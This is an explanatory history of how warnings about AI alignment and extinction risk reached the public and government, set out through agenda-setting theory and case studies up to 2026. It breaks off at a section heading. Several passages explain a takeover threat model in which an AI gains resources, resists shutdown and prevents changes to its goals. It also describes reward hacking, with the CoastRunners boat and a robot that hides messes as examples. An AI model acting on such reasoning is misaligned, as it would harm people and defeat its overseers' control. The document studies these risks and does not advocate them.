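# How AI alignment moved from specialist forums to public and government attention

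## What AI alignment is and how a problem reaches government

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. For about two decades a small number of researchers and writers discussed it, mostly on mailing lists, internet forums and social media, and some of them argued that failure could lead to human extinction. Members of the US Congress took up that argument in September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

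Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people more senior than Coxon had made much the same case at least four times since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning highly capable systems, resigned a year later and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. These counts cover different lengths of time, and a view means only that a post appeared on a screen, but the sixteen-to-one gap between Coxon and Leike still needs explaining, as does the reaction in Washington. The Republican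 senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and Lichtenberg found no comparably fast response from both parties to any of the earlier episodes.

### The alignment problem

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for getting ahead, and the researchers assumed that an agent trained to maximise its score would learn to race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after a boat knocked them over. It drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the course, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The agent was maximising its score, as it had been trained to do, but the score did not measure what the researchers wanted.

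In a boat game the mistake is harmless, because somebody looks at the screen and rewrites the scoring. The argument for extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, is about what happens when that remedy stops working. It starts from the way developers build modern AI systems, which is to adjust an enormous number of internal numerical settings until the system's outputs score well. The system's goals result from this process and are not written line by line. Different goals can produce good test results, just as both racing and circling could raise the score in CoastRunners.

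Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, controls resources and prevents others from changing its goal. A system that plans well would therefore tend to pursue all three, whatever its developers had trained it to do. If the system were a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, people could no longer rely on noticing its plans, outmanoeuvring it or switching it off. If its goals gave no weight to human survival, it might take over the land, energy and materials that people need to live, even without any hostility towards them. Engineers make most technologies safe by trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

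Critics dispute every step. Some doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, or build one soon. Others expect training to instil roughly the intended goals, or expect failures to appear first in weaker systems, while people can still correct them. The conclusion depends on every step, so people who agree on most of them can still give very different odds. Their estimates also refer to different outcomes. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. "Existential risk", a common term in this literature, covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

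### Belief, salience, agenda and law

Much of what political scientists know about how problems reach government comes from harms that people could see. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on Bligh Reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, according to NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency. Seventeen months later the United States enacted the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Four different conditions had to be met for that to happen, and writers on public opinion often fail to distinguish them.

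Belief is what a person holds to be true, such as that a tanker can run aground and ruin a fishery. Salience is how much the issue is on that person's mind. In 1988, many Americans would presumably have agreed that tankers were a hazard if asked, but very few would have raised it themselves. The policy agenda is the short list of problems to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Many problems that reach the agenda never lead to a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks separately why limited attention lets only some problems onto government agendas and why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach them. Congress did not act quickly even with oil on the beaches, and NOAA notes that several more spills came before the vote. In June 1989, three tankers spilled their cargo into US coastal waters within two days.

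Each of the four can change while the others stay the same. A poll in which most respondents agree that AI could be dangerous measures belief, and the result might have been the same in a year when no legislator mentioned the subject. A hundred million views are evidence of exposure, which is relevant to salience but hardly to belief, since people also look at things they think are absurd. A senator calling a risk frightening is some evidence about the agenda, but very little about whether a bill will pass.

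### How attention rises and fades

In the classic study of how news coverage affects the salience of issues, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed only 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They chose people who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, assuming they would be the most open to campaign information. They asked them which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, and noted how prominently each item ran. The correlation between the weight the media gave the main issues and the weight voters gave them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

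In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities tracked news coverage as a whole more closely than coverage of their own party. This counted against a rival explanation, that voters simply absorb news about the side they already favour. McCombs and Shaw called the effect of coverage on voters' priorities agenda-setting. They drew on the political scientist Bernard Cohen's claim that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". On this account, weeks of front-page photographs of oiled seabirds would lead more readers to name pollution when a pollster asked about national problems, but might not change anyone's opinion of the oil industry.

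The correlation is weaker evidence than it is usually taken to be. McCombs and Shaw's tables list five main issues, and a near-perfect correlation is easier to obtain across five points than across fifty. It also doesn't show the direction of influence. Editors may have followed their readers, or both may have been responding to the war in Vietnam. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder produced better evidence in the 1980s. They showed volunteers television news edited to stress particular problems, and found that the volunteers then ranked those problems higher among the nation's problems.

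Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and falls over time, a pattern it named the issue-attention cycle. The cycle has five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and worries specialists but not the public. Oil spills were at this stage in early 1989, when a national research facility for spill response had just closed. In the second, which Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", a dramatic event frightens the public, and people assume that a determined effort will soon fix the problem. In the third, they learn how much a solution would cost. Double-hulled tankers, for example, are more expensive to build, and millions of drivers benefit from the cheap oil that tankers deliver. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem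 and others get bored, while a newer issue competes for their attention. The fifth is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that an issue in this last stage still gets more attention on average than one that has not been through the cycle, and that agencies and programmes founded at the height of alarm tend to outlast it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty of the 1960s and still operating when he wrote. Congress replaced the office within three years of his writing, but Head Start, a preschool programme that began there, is still running. Government reorganisation in the United States has tended to peak during or just after the height of public concern, which supports Downs on the timing.

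Downs argues from examples, and critics have complained that his cycle has too many stages and neglects how one issue can draw attention to another or away from it. Two of his claims still matter a great deal for AI. The first is that public alarm can rise and fall independently of the underlying problem and grow much faster than it, so a jump in attention is poor evidence of a jump in danger. The second is that problems fade from attention under three conditions: most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it has no lasting power to excite. The risk of extinction from AI seems to fit the first condition even though extinction would strike everyone, because Downs reasoned that people stop attending to what they do not feel, and nobody has yet felt this.

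### How attention becomes policy

John Kingdon examined how attention to an issue leads to government action in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book based largely on interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. His framework, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, is meant for conditions of ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The first is problems, which are conditions that people have come to think the government should do something about. The second is policy proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise, often for years before any official asks for one. The third is politics, which includes the national mood, election results and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is a short period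 in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for advocates who have usually promoted their proposal for a long time, try to join the three streams before attention moves elsewhere, but most windows close without any action.

The oil spill fits Kingdon's scheme well. The tanker's grounding supplied the problem. A proposal was already waiting, because Congress had created an oil spill liability fund on paper in 1986 but had not given it the necessary authorisation, as NOAA recounts. The politics became so favourable that both chambers approved the final bill unanimously, according to *1990*, a history page from Alyeska Pipeline, whose pipeline had carried the tanker's cargo to port. The Act authorised the fund and required double hulls on tankers in US waters. It also required the Coast Guard to strengthen its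 rules for tank vessels and their operators, as EPA, the federal environmental regulator, notes. Drafting all of this from nothing after the spill would have taken longer, and public attention might have faded by then. The weakness of Kingdon's scheme is that a window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed. While an issue is still developing, observers can use the scheme to decide what to look for, chiefly whether anyone has a worked-out proposal ready, but not to predict the result.

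Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines what opens a policy window. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Because the public learns of the event so soon, officials and industry can't settle the matter quietly first. The *Exxon Valdez* spill meets every part of the definition. It also shaped the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which bars from Prince William Sound any tanker that spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989, two days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Birkland also compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster alone was not enough to bring about policy change. Organised scientists and engineers used each earthquake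 to press Congress for action. Hardly any such group did this for hurricanes, which led to less action despite the damage they caused.

A resignation only partly fits Birkland's definition. It is sudden, and everyone hears of it at the same time, but it reveals a danger only to people who trust the person resigning.

The last of these tools comes from Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a think tank in Michigan. In the 1990s he developed the idea that only some of the possible positions on an issue are safe for a politician to hold at a given time. After his death, his colleagues named this range of safe positions the Overton window. It shares only a name with Kingdon's policy window, which is a period of time. According to the Mackinac Center, politicians mostly find out where the range lies and stay inside it, while campaigners, writers and events shift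 it. After March 1989, voting for stricter tanker rules carried little political risk, while voting against them carried a good deal. The unanimous votes show this, though they do not show what the members privately believed.

Commentators often reason in a circle about the Overton window. When politicians say new things, they infer that the window has moved, and then use that movement to explain why politicians are saying them. Lichtenberg comes close to this by treating the remarks of Cruz and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, together with the view count, as proof that the window is open on AI extinction. To count as an explanation, the claim needs separate evidence that such remarks had already become less politically risky, for example from polls, elections or the treatment of politicians who spoke earlier.

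This leaves two questions about AI alignment. The first is why it received so little attention for so long, when the argument was public and eminent people were making it. Part of the answer may be that it always received somewhat more attention than the popular account suggests. The second is why attention grew. AI systems may have given people new reasons to worry, years of advocacy or the industry's own publicity may have made people receptive, or one post may have happened to set off an availability cascade, a chain reaction in which a claim gains plausibility through repetition.

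## How the ideas spread between 2000 and 2022

People feared that machines might escape human control before any of the forums existed. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime German codes, argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In 1970 he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, 2012), but nobody founded one for at least two decades.

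### Mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The discussion that led to today's alignment research started on the extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991 for people who hoped technology would overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, joined at the start. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined in 1995, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never went to university, posted heavily in his teens. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also lists Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as members. Muehlhauser says that the investor Peter Thiel and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, also took part in these early online discussions.

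Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In March 1999 he launched a restricted mailing list for people who wanted to bring it about "as fast as possible", in the words of the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). His next list, SL4, sent its first email on 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most startling ideas about future technology. Sometime between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an SL4 member, describes long arguments on the list over whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky's case for danger eventually persuaded the memoirist,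 though not everyone on the list.

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They had discussed the plan that May at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group that promoted nanotechnology. The institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so at this stage it meant to build the AI itself.

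Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time of writing, said that for years it had been little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's own research. He thought its main early text, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), was brilliant, but that it coined new terms where standard ones existed and cited hardly any of the relevant research. This helps to explain why so few academics read it. As late as 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that there were no major works on the subject to cite. Meanwhile, philosophers and computer scientists were building a separate literature on "machine ethics", about how to make ordinary software behave ethically, and had little contact with the institute.

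### Bill Joy's essay and a clause in a federal law

The subject reached a much larger audience in April 2000, two months after SL4 opened, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species" and that people should stop developing them. Many readers dismissed him as a Luddite.

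Congressional staff summarised Joy's essay in their briefing for the House science committee's hearing on nanotechnology on 9 April 2003, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). They noted that many experts thought the essay closer to science fiction, but credited it with energising a debate. They also said that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about murderous swarms of tiny robots, had brought Joy's worries to a wider public. Two of the four witnesses, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, came from the world of the mailing lists. Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, at whose gathering the Singularity Institute's founders had made their plans.

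That November the U.S. Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research, which President George W. Bush signed in December. It requires the federal programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Congress also ordered the National Research Council to study the responsible development of nanotechnology, with AI among the topics. Hardly any voters were thinking about superintelligence when it entered federal law, 23 years before Coxon resigned. The clause probably passed without controversy because it only requires officials to consider the issue and restricts nothing.

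Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the committee, kept raising the subject. He called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons" in a speech that he gave to a conference on health-care technology in 2007 and updated in 2013. Sherman (2007), in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled the experts at the hearing agreeing that a computer would surpass human intelligence in roughly 25 years, although a panel that included Kurzweil was not a fair sample of expert opinion. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop useful computers that lacked "ambition", meaning a survival instinct and a wish to act on the world to secure survival. He observed that his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off. Alignment researchers had a similar worry about systems that resist being switched off, but they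 expected ambition to follow from almost any goal, while Sherman thought designers could leave it out.

### Blogs, Oxford and the first donors

In the winter of 2005–06 Peter Thiel, who had made his money at PayPal, offered to match donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000. The institute launched an annual Singularity Summit in 2006, and met rich and well-connected people more through the Summit than through its publications. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg approached Thiel around the 2010 Summit, and he became an early investor in their company, DeepMind, one of the first frontier AI labs. The Summit's organisers were worried about what such a lab might build, but their event helped it find funding. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

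Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily on probability, common errors of reasoning, quantum mechanics and AI, and his posts became the founding material of LessWrong, a group blog that opened in 2009. He wrote so much about reasoning because, if humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence, people would have to work out the right answer in advance, and he thought they were bad at this kind of thinking. Many readers came for the advice on thinking, or for his popular Harry Potter fan fiction, and met the argument about AI along the way. This gave the argument a larger and more committed readership than it had on SL4. It also tied the argument to a subculture, whose vocabulary and favourite topics outsiders had to work through first.

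Bostrom took a more conventional path, becoming founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he edited with Milan Ćirković. It included two chapters by Yudkowsky, one of them on AI as a danger to the world. The book gave academics and officials who would not have read mailing-list archives a university-press source to cite.

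The field was still tiny in March 2012, when Muehlhauser counted only two major research institutes in the world that focused largely on existential risk, his own and Bostrom's. He estimated that people had spent "hundreds of thousands" of hours over two decades discussing AI risk on the lists, on the blogs and in person. If the total was 200,000 hours, that equals about five people working full time for those two decades. His institute expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in the previous eleven years combined.

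### *Superintelligence*, Musk and Hawking

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He had set out to organise a decade of work by the two institutes, much of it unpublished, and the book brought arguments from the forums to readers who had never heard of LessWrong. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so people had to learn to control such a system before building one.

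Famous people said similar things within months. That spring the physicist Stephen Hawking had published an article with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the long-term impact of AI depended on "whether it can be controlled at all". In October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and suggested some regulatory oversight. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world reported both remarks. Many of the reports carried a picture from the *Terminator* films, and few explained why a machine might threaten people.

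In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tegmark had helped to found, brought Bostrom's circle together with AI researchers from universities and companies at a conference in Puerto Rico. MIRI helped to organise the conference, which was closed to journalists. Afterwards the charity published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers. The letter called for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want, and did not mention extinction. BBC News headlined its report "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for research to expand. Musk then gave the charity $10 million for grants to researchers.

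The letter did not propose a law. In Kingdon's terms, by the end of 2015 there was a problem that millions of people had heard of, but the only policy proposal for officials to take up was research funding. The US government's most visible response, a series of workshops on AI, came sixteen months after the Puerto Rico conference.

### Larger donors and the labs

Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with given resources, gradually became the main source of support. In 2012, Muehlhauser noticed that many people in Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, took AI risk seriously. A few years later, in the words of *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, effective altruism "started to eat AI safety". Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made AI safety a focus area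 in 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* and its companion timeline on MIRI list the sizes of several gifts.

| Year | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | matched gifts up to $100,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
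| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | various, with much of it for AI safety | $15–20 million |

MIRI's three grants total about $12 million, while OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, received $85 million between them. By the end of the decade, the largest donor was giving much more to a company and a Washington institute than to MIRI, which had grown out of SL4. The OpenAI grant gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on the company's board. Jason Matheny, the Georgetown centre's first director, had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute, and he moved to the White House in 2021.

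The ideas entered machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, mainly through the June 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its first two authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were then at Google, and their co-authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. It might knock over a vase that is in its quickest path across the room. It might cover up a mess because its score depends on seeing no mess, the same fault that kept the boat in CoastRunners circling. It might throw away somebody's phone because its owners cannot check every decision. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Or it might bring habits learned on a factory floor into an office, where they are dangerous.

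"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described problems that any machine-learning researcher could work on with the systems of 2016. It argued that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. This approach caught on. OpenAI and DeepMind set up safety teams, which collaborated in 2017 on training systems from people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used a version of that method to make chatbots helpful. In 2021 Amodei, Olah and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. By then the research was established inside the companies building the most capable systems, where it was usually discussed without mention of extinction.

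In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a significant funder of AI safety. People from FTX and its sister company also led a large investment in Anthropic that year. FTX and the fund both collapsed in November, leaving the fund's grantees unsure whether their projects would survive.

### The White House's judgement in 2016

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced its AI workshops in May 2016. It held five, including one on safety and control where Amodei spoke. Its request for public comment drew 161 responses, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from these responses. Bostrom's institute named four "shovel ready" research topics, and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI recommended public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center,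 a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and "high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce called fears of rogue AI a misunderstanding of the technology.

The administration responded on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council described the intelligence explosion and a scenario in which people at best lose control of their destiny and at worst go extinct, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

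The Council gave two reasons. The first was that most private-sector experts thought general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks, was decades away, and the Council agreed. It recalled that Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, when in fact it took forty. The second was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with present risks to safety, security and privacy, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

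The evidence on timing was less settled than the report's conclusion. The officials who introduced the report thought it very unlikely that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years, yet it also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, only 24 years away. The policy argument is better, but it covers only measures worth taking even if superintelligence never arrives. That includes research into reward hacking but not a limit on AI capabilities, which would give up large benefits for nothing if the danger were imaginary. Considering such a limit would require judging how likely the danger was, and the Council's reasoning let officials avoid that judgment.

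MIRI called the result "very promising" because the Council had acknowledged the discussion, recommended research and discussed "Concrete Problems" at length. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was more critical. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and speculated that officials were playing the matter down to avoid alarming the public.

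Press coverage repeated the reassurance. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the sentence about "little impact". In a *Wired* interview published around the same time, President Obama said there was "some prudence" in watching for signs of general intelligence, but he expected later generations to see it coming and deal with it. He also said most people were worried about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity, a remark that the World Economic Forum (2016) picked up. The White House's follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published in December, a month before Obama left office, reflected that priority and dealt with employment and growth.

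In *What Happened*, her memoir of the 2016 presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton wrote that she came home "more alarmed" about AI after every trip to Silicon Valley. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and she wondered afterwards whether she should have. In a November 2017 radio interview, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, she said that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were "sounding an alarm that we're not hearing".

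Clinton's account is valuable because claims about the Overton window often lack independent evidence. As a candidate for president, she had heard the warning from the people who made headlines in 2014, and she says her advisers thought repeating it would lose her votes. However, she wrote this recollection after her defeat, and she may have had more than one alarm in mind. Manning, in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'*, found that she also writes at length in the book about self-driving cars putting truckers and taxi drivers out of work.

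### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

The names for the problem changed as the audience did. In 2000, "Friendly AI" meant a machine that Yudkowsky's institute intended to build, which would improve itself without losing its concern for people. The phrase made sense on SL4, where readers took self-improving machines for granted. It sounded childish to computer scientists, and it assumed that self-improving machines were a real prospect, which most of them doubted.

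"Value alignment", a term that Russell did much to promote from about 2014, describes a relation between a system's goals and what people want, which a researcher can study in a cleaning robot. By 2016 several terms were in use. In the submissions to the White House, the company GoodAI called value alignment an important aspect of "AI safety", while Bostrom's institute wrote of "value learning", or ways for a machine to infer people's preferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. In the same letter it asked for systems with "values aligned" with their users and for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". The Council recommended work towards such a discipline and cited aircraft, bridges and power plants as models.

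The society had accepted much of the vocabulary but rejected the conclusion behind it. This made the research respectable, and a sceptical professor and a believer in the intelligence explosion could now apply for the same grant. It also means that the spread of the vocabulary is a poor measure of the spread of the warning. In 2021, the UN Secretary-General called for regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". The phrase had roots on the forums, but a diplomat reading it would have thought of human rights and discrimination.

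### How far the subject was confined to forums

Until about 2012, people developed arguments about AI alignment mostly in niche forums. After that, a growing share of the work took place in universities and companies, though the number of people involved stayed small. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI in 2022, with a range from 200 to 1,000.

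Warnings about superhuman AI reached people outside specialist forums from the start. Bill Joy published his in *Wired* in 2000, the year the Singularity Institute opened. Congress mentioned superhuman AI in a subordinate clause of a 2003 law, and by the end of 2016 Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton had both discussed the subject with Elon Musk or people like him. Officials considered the risk of extinction, but they decided it could wait and turned to AI's effect on jobs.

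They may have found it easy to put off because they rarely saw the whole argument in one place. The 2016 report describes machines beyond human control on its eighth page and, on its thirty-third, a robot that covers up messes to improve its score. It treats loss of control as distant speculation and the robot's behavior as an engineering problem, and never mentions that alignment researchers feared loss of control largely because of that kind of behavior.

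## Waves of attention from ChatGPT to the summer of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million used it in January. Over the next three and a half years, warnings about superhuman AI reached heads of government, a federal courtroom and the bestseller lists. Attention surged in 2023, governments backed away from the subject in 2024 and early 2025, and attention then returned more strongly than before.

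### ChatGPT and the pause letter

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". The chatbot's replies to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, included declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and reported that it scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

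Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 open letter, published another open letter. Stein-Perlman (2023) linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 March, in *FLI open letter*. The signatories, among them Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but did not use the word "extinction". The charity explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover other AI research or products already on the market.

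No lab paused, though more than 1,800 people had signed the letter by 31 March. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that count, and also that four researchers whose work the letter cited had concerns about it. Some critics thought that talk of an apocalypse distracted people from harms that AI was already doing, such as discrimination.

### From *TIME* to the White House in 21 hours

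In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had not signed the open letter calling for a pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. *TIME* published the article on 29 March, and a reporter quoted it to the White House press secretary the next afternoon.

Most of Yudkowsky's argument in TIME was old. He wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people but could use their atoms "for something else", almost the same words he had used in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. His demands went far beyond those of the pause letter. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall over time. He also wanted governments to track every specialised AI chip sold and, if a country outside the agreement built a large computing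 cluster, to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

At 7:30 p.m. UTC, a member called jacquesthibs (2023) posted extracts from the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the article's title. By 10:06 he was "deeply concerned". He expected the article to fail and to make people who had been sympathetic lose trust in alignment researchers. An hour later another member, lilly, disagreed. She thought that people who had used ChatGPT would see at once why a powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving technology was dangerous. At 11:37 jacquesthibs replied with links to 19 critical tweets.

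Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, ran the story under the same headline and drew 352 comments. On LessWrong, in the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter predicted that the message would not "truly land with a wider audience", while another said a friend with no technical background had just sent them the link. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether a prominent member of the community should be proposing airstrikes on countries that had never signed the treaty.

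On 30 March, forum member lilly reported that she had sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI or belong to the movement. All four wanted developers to slow down or adopt more safeguards, though two found the tone excessive and one did not understand why an AI would want people's atoms. A poll from around that time gave better evidence of public concern than this small sample. It found that 46 per cent of Americans, and 60 per cent of those under 30, were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth.

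The White House briefing started 51 minutes after lilly's comment. Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, took questions about guns, the debt ceiling and an American reporter whom Russia had just detained. She then called on a man identified in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Doocy asked first about the pause letter. At about 3:16 p.m., 44 minutes into the recording transcribed by Rev (2023), he quoted an expert who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this "does not sound good".

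The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre referred five times to a "comprehensive process" and three times to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had been published the previous October and was mainly about discrimination, privacy and faulty automated decisions. After two and a half minutes she thanked Doocy "for the drama", and the next reporter returned to the detention in Russia, which he called "a little more serious topic".

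Doocy raised Yudkowsky's argument at the White House briefing 21 hours and 15 minutes after the magazine published it, but he left out almost all of it. He quoted the conclusion without the reasons and mentioned only one of the proposals, the pause. He also asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on whether machines were conscious. Jean-Pierre answered by citing a policy written for other problems. The exchange shows that a warning printed in a national magazine could reach an official quickly without anyone in the room having to consider whether it was true.

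Early on 31 March, 27 hours after predicting a loss of credibility, forum member jacquesthibs wrote that things had "blown up way more than I expected" and that he could now imagine much more money for alignment research, partly because Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter. That day Yudkowsky denied that he had called for nuclear strikes. He had written that governments should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation when they enforced a ban, and many people online had described this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons first.

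### From Hinton's departure to Bletchley Park

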